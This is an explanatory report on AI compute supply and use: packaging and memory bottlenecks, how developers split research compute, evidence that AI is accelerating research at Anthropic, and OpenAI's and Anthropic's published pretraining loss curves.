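Estimates of the packaging shortage vary. TechSoda's *The real bottleneck in AI chips isn't capacity* cites a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that CoWoS capacity would reach 120,000–140,000 wafers a month by the end of 2026 and that the shortfall would shrink from about 20% to 10% over the year. The analyst Handel Jones, quoted in the New York Times article, estimated the shortfall at about 30%. In July, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, called capacity "extremely tight" (Wang 2026, *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*). *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen 2026) reports that it was still short in September.

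Some of the tightness in packaging supply may be deliberate. Chiam and colleagues point out that TSMC plans its packaging around the supply of 3 nm wafers and would gain nothing from packaging lines with no dies to package. Packaging is also easier to expand than logic. The equipment takes at least seven to nine months to arrive, and *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027* (Chen, 2026) reports industry talk that TSMC's CoWoS output will reach at least 200,000 wafers a month in 2027.

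TSMC has outsourced some CoWoS work to the packaging firms ASE and Amkor. Intel offers an alternative called EMIB, which connects dies through small silicon bridges in the substrate instead of a full interposer, and Google and Amazon are adopting it to different degrees. These suppliers make packaging less of a choke point than it was in 2024, but according to Jones, TSMC still does about 95% of all advanced packaging.

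Substrates, a less familiar weak point, need an insulating film called ABF for their wiring layers. The Japanese company Ajinomoto has over 95% of the ABF market, according to *Ajinomoto reportedly cuts ABF chip packaging film supply to China by 30%* (James, 2026). Larger AI packages need larger substrates, and *The ABF substrate data center roadmap* (Uko, 2026) describes a resulting supply crunch. By September the bottleneck was shifting from materials to substrate-making equipment, according to *AI chip upgrades shift substrate supply bottleneck from upstream materials to equipment* (Wu, 2026).

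### Power and buildings

An accelerator needs about two kilowatts, including its share of cooling and networking, though the exact figure depends on the model and the site. A gigawatt can therefore power about 500,000 accelerators. Because a site of that size takes about two years to build, sites for the chips of late 2028 have to be under construction by the end of 2026. Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion, for example, to reach the computing capacity of 3.7 million H100s by January 2028, more than twice that of the largest known site today.

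If power were the binding constraint, finished accelerators would pile up unused and customers would delay their orders. TSMC's customers were not delaying orders in early 2026. Stratechery's *TSMC Risk* quotes Wei telling investors that cloud companies had started work on their power supply five or six years earlier and now regarded TSMC's silicon as the bottleneck.

TSMC said in October that demand still exceeded supply after it had allowed for power, construction and its customers' finances (박, 2026, *TSMC "반도체 수요 둔화 징후 전혀 없다"…AI 투자 우려 반박*). It had sent its own teams to check American sites, and it expected supply to be tighter in 2027 than in 2026. TSMC was trying to reassure investors while chip shares were falling. But it also had good reason to check carefully, because it was spending $60–64 billion on new capacity in 2026 and would suffer if its customers had nowhere to put the chips.

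Power can still hold back a developer whose site is delayed, but it is a weaker limit on the industry as a whole, because developers can build where electricity is available and replace old chips with ones that do more work per watt. At the end of 2026, memory is probably the tightest constraint on the total number of accelerators, with 3 nm logic close behind.

### China's supply of HBM

Chinese chip designers have a more severe memory problem, because US export rules cut them off from the main suppliers at the end of 2024. Chinese companies stocked up on HBM before then, and Epoch AI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Samsung shipped them about 7 million stacks in December 2024 alone. Huawei's Ascend 910B uses four stacks, so this would be enough for 1.75 million of those processors, or 875,000 of the later type that combines two 910B dies. That is about as many processors as Huawei made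 in 2025, although other Chinese companies will have wanted some of the memory too.

Such a stockpile delays the effect of a restriction by a year or so. After that, Chinese output depends on how much HBM Chinese factories can make and how much companies can smuggle in or recover from other products. Huawei probably has dies to spare, so twice as much HBM could nearly double its output if packaging kept up. It may not, because Ajinomoto has reportedly told customers in mainland China that it will cut their ABF film supply by 30%, and China makes less than 5% of the film it needs. Huawei could still get enough film if AI chips took priority over less valuable products.

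The export rules also helped American companies, because when memory limits how many chips can be built, keeping it from one group of buyers lets the others build more. Buyers other than the four US designers received 36% of the world's HBM in the last quarter of 2024 and 15% in the next quarter. Nvidia's share rose from 46% in 2024 to 69% in 2025, which Epoch AI attributes to this shift and to the larger amount of memory in each Nvidia chip. China had probably been buying mostly an older generation of HBM, so memory makers had to change what they produced before Nvidia could benefit.

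Restrictions on finished chips can leave HBM and packaging capacity tied up in unsold stock. When the United States blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 to China in April 2025, Nvidia was left with an estimated 600,000–700,000 of them. Each had already used HBM and packaging capacity that could have gone into a chip for an American developer.

### From the number of chips to what they achieve

Component supply limits how many accelerators can be made, but their total computing power can grow faster than their number. TSMC's CoWoS capacity nearly doubled in 2025, while the total computing power of AI chips sold was growing 2.5-fold a year, partly because each new package does more arithmetic.

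A shortage does not necessarily affect a developer's best model first. Chiam and colleagues report that Anthropic added $6 billion in annualised revenue in February 2026 and would have added more if it had had more compute. Whether the shortage also slowed the company's next model depends on how Anthropic divided its chips between customers and research.

Developers with the same number of chips can also get very different results. Suppose one developer's chips do useful arithmetic at 40% of their maximum speed and another's at 20%. The first gets twice as much training from the same hardware. If its methods also need only half as much compute for a given result, its advantage is as large as if it had four times as many chips. Developers find such methods largely by experiment, which also requires chips.

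## Research compute and the experiments behind a model

Developers use only a small part of their chips for the training runs that produce released models. They use most of the rest to serve customers or to run experiments that help researchers decide how to train the next model. A chip shortage can therefore slow progress even if every planned training run goes ahead, because researchers can test fewer ideas.

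### What the chips do

A researcher with an idea for a better training method usually starts by training one small model with the method and an otherwise identical one without it. Many ideas that help a small model do nothing for a large one, so the researcher repeats the comparison at several sizes. A hypothetical method might save 30% of the compute at 10^22 FLOP, 20% at 10^23 and 10% at 10^24. It helps at every size tested, but if the trend continues, it will save nothing at 10^25 and require extra compute at 10^26.

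Tests near full size are the most informative, but they use a lot of compute. For a final run of 10^26 FLOP, 500 trials at a thousandth of that size would together use half as much compute as the final run, and ten trials at a tenth of that size would use as much as the final run. A developer that ran both sets of trials would use only 40% of its FLOP for the final run, even if nothing failed.

Some training runs fail because they become unstable partway through or produce a model too weak to release. Developers also spend compute on synthetic data, which is text or worked solutions that an existing model generates to train a new one. They discard much of this material, so producing the usable part takes more compute than its length suggests.

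In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) list further uses of compute that the usual division into training and serving obscures. A company's own coding agents, its tests of new models, and the classifiers that detect misuse all need chips. Other chips sit idle as spares or in new racks that are not yet running. Serving customers can also help research, because developers train on some of the conversations.

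Most experiments fit on clusters of a few thousand chips or fewer, which a developer can rent in many places, whereas a very large run needs a huge, closely connected cluster. Outsiders can therefore miss most of the research, and laws can leave it out if their thresholds count only the final run.

### The final run's share of spending

Companies rarely publish how they divide their compute. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their research spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with the cost of the companies' final runs, counting both pretraining and post-training. It also compares the results with an earlier Epoch AI estimate for OpenAI.

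| Company | Period of spending | R&D compute spending | Share for final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |

OpenAI's final runs, including the one for GPT-4.5, cost about $0.5 billion.

For the two Chinese companies, the totals come from the listing documents, but the cost of the final runs is an estimate. Denain and Wu started with the FLOP behind each released model and calculated

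cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour.

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that training achieves. Denain and Wu assumed that it was mostly between 15% and 35% for pretraining, and lower for reinforcement learning. They assumed a price of $1.50 to $3.00 per chip-hour. With the middle of both ranges, a pretraining run of 10^24 FLOP on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market, would cost $2.5 million. The cost ranges from $1.2 million (35% utilisation at $1.50) to $5.6 million (15% utilisation at $3.00). To reflect this uncertainty in their results, they repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values.

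These estimates have wide error bars. MiniMax's video model Hailuo 02 cost between $5 million and $51 million to train (a 90% interval), which is 4% to 36% of the company's R&D compute spending. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with an interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. That figure is somewhat too low, because the total still includes Hailuo's experiments. Z.ai's 12.3% is probably too high, because the company disclosed its spending on outside computing services but not the cost of its own research hardware.

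Timing is another source of error. A developer pays for training before it releases a model, so Denain and Wu matched each period's spending with models released one quarter later. If spending triples every year, getting that delay wrong by a quarter changes the result by about 30%.

These are also shares of money, and shares of FLOP could differ. Experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than a final run because of failed jobs, debugging and waiting. If a final run took 10% of the money at 40% utilisation and everything else ran at 20%, the final run would account for 18% of the FLOP. Besides small experiments, the remainder includes synthetic data and any large model that the company trained but never released.

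The conclusion is fairly safe for OpenAI, because the estimate would have to be wrong by a factor of five for final runs to reach half of the total. It is less safe for MiniMax, where an error of a little over a factor of two would be enough.

### What a follower can skip

If most research spending goes to finding out what works, a company that already knows should need to spend much less. For example, if a leader uses 90 units of compute on experiments and 10 on the final run, a follower with the leader's recipe could use 10 units to adapt it and 10 on its own final run, a fifth of the leader's total. A follower without the recipe can still narrow its search once it learns that a method works.

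Denain and Wu expected followers to devote a larger share of their R&D compute to final training runs. MiniMax fits this prediction, and Anthropic has accused it of extracting over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on. Z.ai does not, because its share is close to OpenAI's.

Three companies are too few to settle the question, especially since MiniMax's higher share depends on one family of video models. The share is also an indirect test, because a follower might spend the compute it saves on its own experiments and end up with the same share as a leader. A company that released several models from one recipe would have a high share without copying anyone. Total spending is more suggestive, since each Chinese company spent less than 5% of what OpenAI did. But their models did not match OpenAI's, and they were working later, with better methods available.

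### Who holds the compute

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers were using at the end of 2025 for research, training and serving combined. The estimates draw on disclosed power capacity, financial filings and analysts' figures.

| Developer | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
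| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The five together probably had less than half of the world's working AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026). Much of the rest is used to recommend videos and advertisements, run open-weight models or serve smaller companies. A leading developer can therefore get more compute by outbidding other users, without waiting for new chips. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year to rent part of SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 and all of Colossus 1, which has the capacity of about 300,000 H100s.

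This room for growth will not last long. OpenAI's computing power has been growing about fourfold a year and the world's about threefold. If OpenAI and Anthropic together held 20% of the world's computing power and both kept growing fourfold a year, they would have 40% in two and a half years and about 80% within five. After that, their growth would depend on how fast the industry could produce chips and memory.

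OpenAI split its compute about evenly between R&D and serving users in 2025, after giving R&D the larger share in 2024. If final training runs still took a tenth of R&D compute, they used about 5% of OpenAI's total. Anthropic gave R&D a larger share than OpenAI did in 2025. According to its filing for a stock market listing, its compute cost $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, with most going to R&D and less than a third to serving customers (Downing 2026, *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*).

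A developer short of research compute could move chips from serving customers to research, but customers help pay for the chips. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal*, reports that compute costs rose to 58% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026. At that level, a large cut in service would soon leave less money for research.

Anthropic has also begun to publish how it uses its research compute. In September 2026, its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that developers regularly report their compute allocation and how much of their research is done by AI. In the week of July 13–20, AI-driven work used about 12% of Anthropic's R&D compute and safety work about 6%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. Campbell (2026)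 reports in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that, by another of the company's measures, Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development. Anthropic classified the work itself, and one week may not be typical.

### Compute or researchers

A large research budget doesn't prove that compute is the bottleneck in research, because researchers could instead be short of good ideas or of time to write the code that tests them.

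Some people think compute is the limit because a large experiment takes weeks regardless of how many researchers are available. They argue that ideas are already plentiful and extra staff would only lengthen the queue for chips. Others argue that skilled researchers get more from the same chips by finding small tests that predict large results, dropping bad ideas early and writing more efficient code. The estimates from four firms discussed earlier could support either side.

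How much AI can speed up its own development depends on whether labour can replace compute in experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* divides building a model into engineering, such as writing code and overseeing training, and research, which includes deciding what to try. AI that does either adds to the supply of labour. If experiments were strictly limited by compute, the added labour would help only until every chip was busy with worthwhile tests. If labour can partly replace compute, adding more keeps speeding up progress, though less than proportionally.

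Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress through higher productivity would take an uplift about ten times as large as the one it observed. If the observed uplift was fourfold, that would mean about 40-fold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (Mythos is an Anthropic model) disputes this estimate. It guesses that making researchers work about five times as fast would be enough, and says the figure in the AI Futures Project's model is around eight.

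These guesses are further apart than they may look. Suppose that making researchers s times as fast makes progress s^a times as fast. Then doubling progress requires

s^a = 2, so a = log 2 / log s.

With s = 40, a is 0.19. With s = 8 it is 0.33, and with s = 5 it is 0.43. Making researchers ten times faster would speed up progress by a factor of 1.5 if a is 0.19, and by a factor of 2.7 if a is 0.43. No one has tested which estimate is right by giving similar teams different amounts of compute and AI help for months.

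AI agents that do research compete for chips with the experiments they design. The chips needed to run them are falling relative to other computing. Capacity for running AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while general computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. If agents also learn to design experiments that use less compute, they will ease the limits on both compute and labour.

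### Has AI sped up research at Anthropic?

The most detailed evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent eleven weeks examining internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staffing and AI use, and held about fifteen interviews. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though METR would not be surprised if the true figure was nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

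The main measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) estimates that these scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval: 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give results from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the result was 1.4. Either Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'.

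Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR guesses AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration, though it thinks other factors probably played a part in late 2025. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and it found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

Outsiders cannot check much of this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) regrets that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, including the analysis of bottlenecks. The company said it was removing information that "could accelerate other AI developers".

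The 80% figure has drawn a specific objection. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that when AI makes researchers more productive, a company has good reason to buy more research compute too, because each chip now has better ideas to test. Tadepalli uses a formula from Redwood Research:

software progress ∝ (labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45.

If AI doubles effective labour and nothing else changes, progress becomes 2^0.55 = 1.46 times as fast. If the company also doubles its research compute, progress becomes twice as fast. On a logarithmic scale, labour accounts for 55% of that doubling and compute for 45%. Multiplying METR's 80% by 55% gives 44% for AI's direct contribution, which is consistent with Tadepalli's conclusion that AI's share is below half.

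The distinction between gains from AI and gains from extra compute matters to a government because a limit on research compute would remove part of the total gain, whatever prompted the company to buy the chips. This is true even if AI made the chips worth buying and could therefore be credited with the extra compute as well.

A weaker point in the argument is its assumption that the company can buy as much compute as it wants at a steady price. Epoch AI reports that the price of a chip-hour rose about 30% from the start of 2026 to May. Under Tadepalli's formula, a 30% higher price would cut the optimal amount of research compute by nearly 40% if the value of each unit of progress stayed fixed.

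Anthropic has nevertheless bought a great deal of compute. Its compute spending was reportedly about $3 billion in the first quarter of 2026, and *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third. The long-run trend of fourfold growth a year would only have doubled spending over those six months. However, some of the increase went to serving customers, and the faster progress that METR measured began in October 2025, before this surge. Research compute probably explains part of the acceleration in 2026 but not its start.

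In the discussion thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist offers a different explanation for the start. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the best ECI scores to April 2024, roughly when developers began using reinforcement learning to train models that reason at length. According to nostalgebraist, that change came almost entirely from OpenAI's models, and Anthropic's showed a similar one only in late 2025. Anthropic may have gained from the same training method later. This would fit METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, and perhaps also the smaller acceleration across all developers. A single change of method would produce one lasting increase in speed, while AI that keeps improving its own development should make progress faster and faster. A year of data is too short to show which is happening.

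Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration" that depends partly on the cause. Progress must be twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI, rather than more compute or other inputs, must be a plausible cause. Anthropic told investors that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, thinks METR's findings show that the company already has. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) finds it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed an early warning threshold.

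## Pretraining compute

Pretraining is the stage in which a developer uses chips and research results to make a new model, and it's the stage lawmakers most often try to measure. For years it seemed to explain most AI progress, because each GPT model used about 100 times as much compute as the one before and was clearly better. OpenAI broke that pattern in 2025, and in late 2026 it published data that help explain what happened.

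### Learning by prediction

A model begins pretraining with random parameters. The training program gives it text, and at each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next. OpenAI's and most other published losses use natural logarithms instead of bits, a calculation that Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, describes. On this scale, a probability of 0.8 for the correct token gives an error of 0.22, and a probability of 0.05 gives 3.0. (Dividing by 0.69 converts these figures to bits.)

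The program then calculates how a tiny change in each parameter would change the loss, and moves every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this with new text, often millions of tokens at a time, for weeks or months.

Better prediction requires more than grammar. A model guessing the next line of a program does better if it can keep track of what the program is doing. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks that the other methods in AI mostly harness the intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large body of data. Raschka makes the more modest claim that pretraining gives the model knowledge and later training lets the model use it.

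The compute for a run follows from the number of parameters, N, and the number of training tokens, D. To process one token, the model does about one multiplication and one addition per parameter, or 2N FLOP. Working out the corrections takes about twice as much again, so each token costs 6N and the whole run costs

C = 6ND.

### The scaling law

Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind measured how loss depends on N and D in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted the formula

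L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b.

E is the part of the loss that no model could remove, because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the extra loss from the model's limited size, and the third is the extra loss from limited training data. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, a = 0.34 and b = 0.28.

DeepMind also trained a model called Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, which took 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. The formula gives it a loss of

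L = 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.94.

With ten times the compute, a developer could make both the model and the dataset √10 (about 3.2) times as large. That means 221 billion parameters and 4.4 trillion tokens, and the loss becomes

L = 1.69 + 0.056 + 0.118 = 1.86.

Another tenfold increase in compute would bring the loss to 1.81. The first tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.07 and the second by 0.05, because each removes about 30% of the remaining reducible loss. The first increase raises the typical probability that the model gives to the correct token from 14.4% to 15.5%. Even a small change in average error can go with a large change in what a model can do, because most tokens are easy to predict and the hard ones are often those that matter.

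These constants are now of historical interest. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu et al., 2024) reconstructed part of DeepMind's data from a chart and found that the published constants fitted it badly. The refit has a higher floor (E = 1.82) and steeper exponents (0.35 and 0.37), and the same tenfold increase lowers the loss by 0.05 instead of 0.07. It also puts the best model for Chinchilla's compute budget at about 73 billion parameters, close to DeepMind's choice, whereas the original constants gave about 32 billion, less than half of what DeepMind chose. Both sets of constants describe one type of model trained on one collection of text, and developers today fit their own curves for their own methods.

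The refit also helps explain why developers often choose smaller models than the formula recommends. Halving Chinchilla's size and doubling its training data would leave the training compute unchanged and raise the loss by only about 0.005, while halving the compute needed to generate each token for customers.

### The pause of 2025

In autumn 2024, news reports began to claim that AI companies were getting too little from larger pretraining runs. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025, and its reception seemed to confirm these reports. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Epoch AI's Josh You says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than Claude 3.6 Sonnet, a smaller model from Anthropic. Another hundredfold increase in training compute would have taken about 10^27 FLOP, but GPT-5, released in August, probably used less compute than GPT-4.5. Many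 people concluded that scaling was finished.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes the decrease to OpenAI finding that post-training was cheaper to scale than pretraining. Most language models had previously used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. Around September 2024, new ways of training models to reason made post-training much more productive. Epoch AI estimated that these methods could cut the pretraining compute needed for a given level of performance by a factor of ten. As a rough illustration, a developer that had spent $200 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training could now get the same result with $20 million and $2 million.

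Epoch AI thinks OpenAI didn't apply the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5 because it lacked the time. Post-training a larger model takes more chips and more experiments, and OpenAI would also have needed more high-quality training tasks. Meanwhile, Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at coding. So OpenAI pushed post-training as far as it could on a smaller model and released the result.

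The other part of the explanation is a shortage of chips. Josh You told Transformer that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025 and that a run of 10^27 FLOP would need at least 200,000 of them, probably more. At 10^15 FLOP per second and 40% utilisation, finishing in 90 days takes

10^27 / (0.4 × 10^15 × 7.8 × 10^6) = 320,000 chips,

or nearly two-thirds of what OpenAI had. It would have had to turn away customers or stop most of its experiments for three months. You also pointed out that a hundredfold step every two years requires a tenfold increase in compute every year. Even a step every three years requires nearly fivefold growth.

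The pause was therefore at least partly a choice to use scarce chips where they helped most. This only partly supports the importance of pretraining, because some developers did build very large models and gained little from them. xAI's Grok 4 had more pretraining than any earlier model, according to Transformer, but wasn't markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more than three times the compute of GPT-4 and, as Epoch AI notes, didn't clearly beat the best models from competitors. A smaller training run can easily produce a better model if its methods are better.

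GPT-4.5 looks better in hindsight. Anthropic has since compared OpenAI's models on loss and on its own version of the ECI, and oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) lists the figures. GPT-4.5 had a loss of about 0.876, compared with 0.904 for GPT-4o, and scored 137 to GPT-4o's 127. Ten points is about seven months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. But OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. More pretraining had improved capability, but reinforcement learning had improved it more and cost much less.

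Epoch AI expected the pause to be short. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute about tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that starts at 1% of the pretraining budget would cost as much as pretraining in eight months. Epoch AI predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5, but warned that a lack of good data or training tasks could prevent this. Josh You did not expect a new run of 10^27 FLOP before 2027. Bob McGrew, formerly OpenAI's chief research officer, similarly argued that developers were delaying larger pretraining runs until gains from reasoning became as expensive as gains from scale.

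### OpenAI's loss figures

On November 22, 2026, Pachocki published the pretraining losses of OpenAI's 13 models since GPT-3.5, partly to propose shared limits on AI development. Developers had almost never disclosed such data before. The losses were measured on a fixed set of code from OpenAI's own codebase that the company had kept out of training.

GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Except for GPT-4.5, later models barely improved on this for almost three years. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that the loss of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, was hardly better than GPT-4's. The loss began to fall again with GPT-5.3 and had dropped a long way by GPT-6.2 Astra. An internal model has an even lower loss.

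For METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to pretraining loss over time, meeting in February 2026 (*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, 2026). The loss fell by about 0.022 a year before that point and about 0.156 a year after it, seven times as fast. Nine months at the later rate would lower the loss by 0.12, more than five years at the earlier rate would. The factor of seven depends on how one draws the lines, and METR has since given a range of four to ten, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

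One explanation is that OpenAI may have fixed its pretraining problems, applied all the improvements it had accumulated, and then used chips it had bought while those problems lasted. In a forum comment in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) notes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years and that its president, Greg Brockman, described the new model of about March 2026 as the result of two years of research. Very large runs take three or four months, so OpenAI had time for one or two more before GPT-6.2.

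If gw is right, the steep fall is a one-time recovery, and the rate should drop once OpenAI has used up the backlog. Mowshowitz reads the same data as further evidence that AI progress is accelerating and will probably keep accelerating. Lorica (2026) reports in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that Pachocki expects another burst of improvements in training methods could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. There is less than a year of data, which is too little to tell which of them is right.

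### Anthropic's curve

Anthropic responded on December 4 with its own loss curve, published in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). The curve runs from Claude 1 to the company's recent internal models, according to *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026). Anthropic measures loss on its own code and in its own units, so readers can compare the shapes of the two companies' curves but can't tell from them which company has the better pretrained model.

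Anthropic's loss kept falling during the years when OpenAI's was nearly flat. It also seems to have fallen faster in 2026, but according to Techkoll, METR finds this change less clear than OpenAI's. This difference between the companies supports the backlog explanation, because a company that had improved its pretraining steadily would have less to catch up on, while a general acceleration of AI research should have shown up at both. It isn't strong evidence, because Anthropic could have benefited from AI-assisted research earlier or later than OpenAI did.

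Even at Anthropic, models with similar loss have sometimes differed in capability. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same loss, but oaoage lists their scores on the company's index as 130, 133 and 140.

### Rising capability at a constant loss

Between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, OpenAI's models went from answering questions to working through long programming tasks, while their pretraining loss barely moved. The simplest interpretation is that capability stopped depending on pretraining. The 2024 acceleration in OpenAI's ECI scores that nostalgebraist pointed out falls in the middle of this period. GPT-4o and o3 have nearly equal loss but differ by 22 ECI points.

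This is good evidence that pretraining was not the binding constraint at OpenAI during those years. It doesn't show that pretraining was unimportant. Reinforcement learning started from a pretrained model and drew on what that model had already learned, and nobody has obtained similar results from a model with GPT-3.5's loss by post-training alone.

Pretraining can also improve while loss stays constant. A developer that finds a way to halve the parameters needed for a given loss can build a better model of the same size, or an equally good one that costs half as much to run. If it builds the smaller model, its loss curve stays flat. Epoch AI notes that developers were concentrating on relatively small models at the time, partly because the new reasoning methods were easier to scale on them.

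The gains of the flat years may also have been narrower than the ECI suggests. Epoch AI looked for a speed-up on four measures and found it on three. The exception was an index built from WeirdML, a machine-learning benchmark in which models get only five attempts to submit working code and cannot use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that reinforcement learning had not focused on conditions like these. If so, better pretraining might have helped with kinds of work that post-training had not targeted.

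The best estimate of how much progress occurs at a constant loss comes from open-weight models, because anyone can measure their loss on the same text. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, took 19 reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with 8 billion to 1 trillion parameters. Ivanov fitted each model's ECI score to the loss of its pretrained base model and to its release date:

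ECI = constant + k₁ × loss + k₂ × date.

The formula explains 90% of the variation in scores. Among models with the same loss, scores rose by 6.9 points a year (95% interval: 4.8 to 9.0), compared with 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. About half of the progress (interval: 35% to 75%) therefore came without any improvement in loss.

Ivanov doesn't know whether this holds for the leading closed models, and the calculation can't prove that lower loss caused the other half of the improvement. Developers that are good at pretraining are probably good at post-training too, so some of the improvement that the formula attributes to loss may have other causes. Still, open-weight models improved a lot without better pretraining and about twice as fast with it, which is evidence against the views that pretraining explains all of the improvement or none of it.

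### The steep fall and what came with it

The fall in loss since February 2026 came with large gains in capability. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.2 an ECI score of 152. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol then scored 162, and that GPT-6 Astra, released nine months after GPT-5.2, scored 166. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and credits years of work on pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment together.

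GPT-5.2 had gained only about two points on GPT-5 in four months. Its score has an interval of 149 to 157, and the scores may come from different fits of the index, so they are only weak evidence that post-training on an old base model was yielding smaller gains and that better pretraining restarted progress.

A bigger difficulty is that capability gains have sped up much less than the decline in loss. According to Techkoll, neither the ECI nor METR's own capability index shows a break in trend when OpenAI's loss starts to fall faster. GPT-6 Astra scores 14 points higher than GPT-5.2, a gain of about 19 points a year, but the frontier as a whole was already gaining 16.6 points a year, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited by Ivanov.

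In the earlier comparison of GPT-4o and GPT-4.5, a loss that was 0.028 lower accompanied a score ten points higher. At that ratio, one might have expected a fall in loss of 0.156 a year to raise the index by more than 50 points a year, before any gains from reinforcement learning. Two models are a weak basis for estimating the ratio, but the gap between 50 and 19 points is large.

To explain this, METR hypothesizes that OpenAI's models also changed in how well they use additional output tokens, for example when they reason for longer before answering. This skill may have improved quickly while OpenAI's loss was flat and more slowly once the loss began to fall. Both indices let models use many tokens, so the two changes could roughly cancel out. METR published the hypothesis as a note that had received less review than a full report.

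Simpler explanations are possible. OpenAI may have used fewer chips for reinforcement learning once pretraining started to produce gains again. Learning how to post-train a much stronger base model may also take time, in which case some of the benefit is still to come. Or the pretrained models may have improved less than the fall in loss suggests.

### Doubts about the measurement

The first doubt, which Mowshowitz mentions, is that the published figures may not correct for a change in how OpenAI splits text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. For example, a model might predict a file of 1,000 old tokens with an average loss of 0.90, for a total loss of 900. If the new method splits the same file into 950 longer tokens, a model that predicts the file equally well has an average loss of 900/950, or 0.947. The difference of 0.047 is as large as two years of progress at OpenAI's earlier rate,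 so without a correction the chart could hide real improvements between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. A correction would then show more progress in the flat years, but it would not explain the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed its tokens again.

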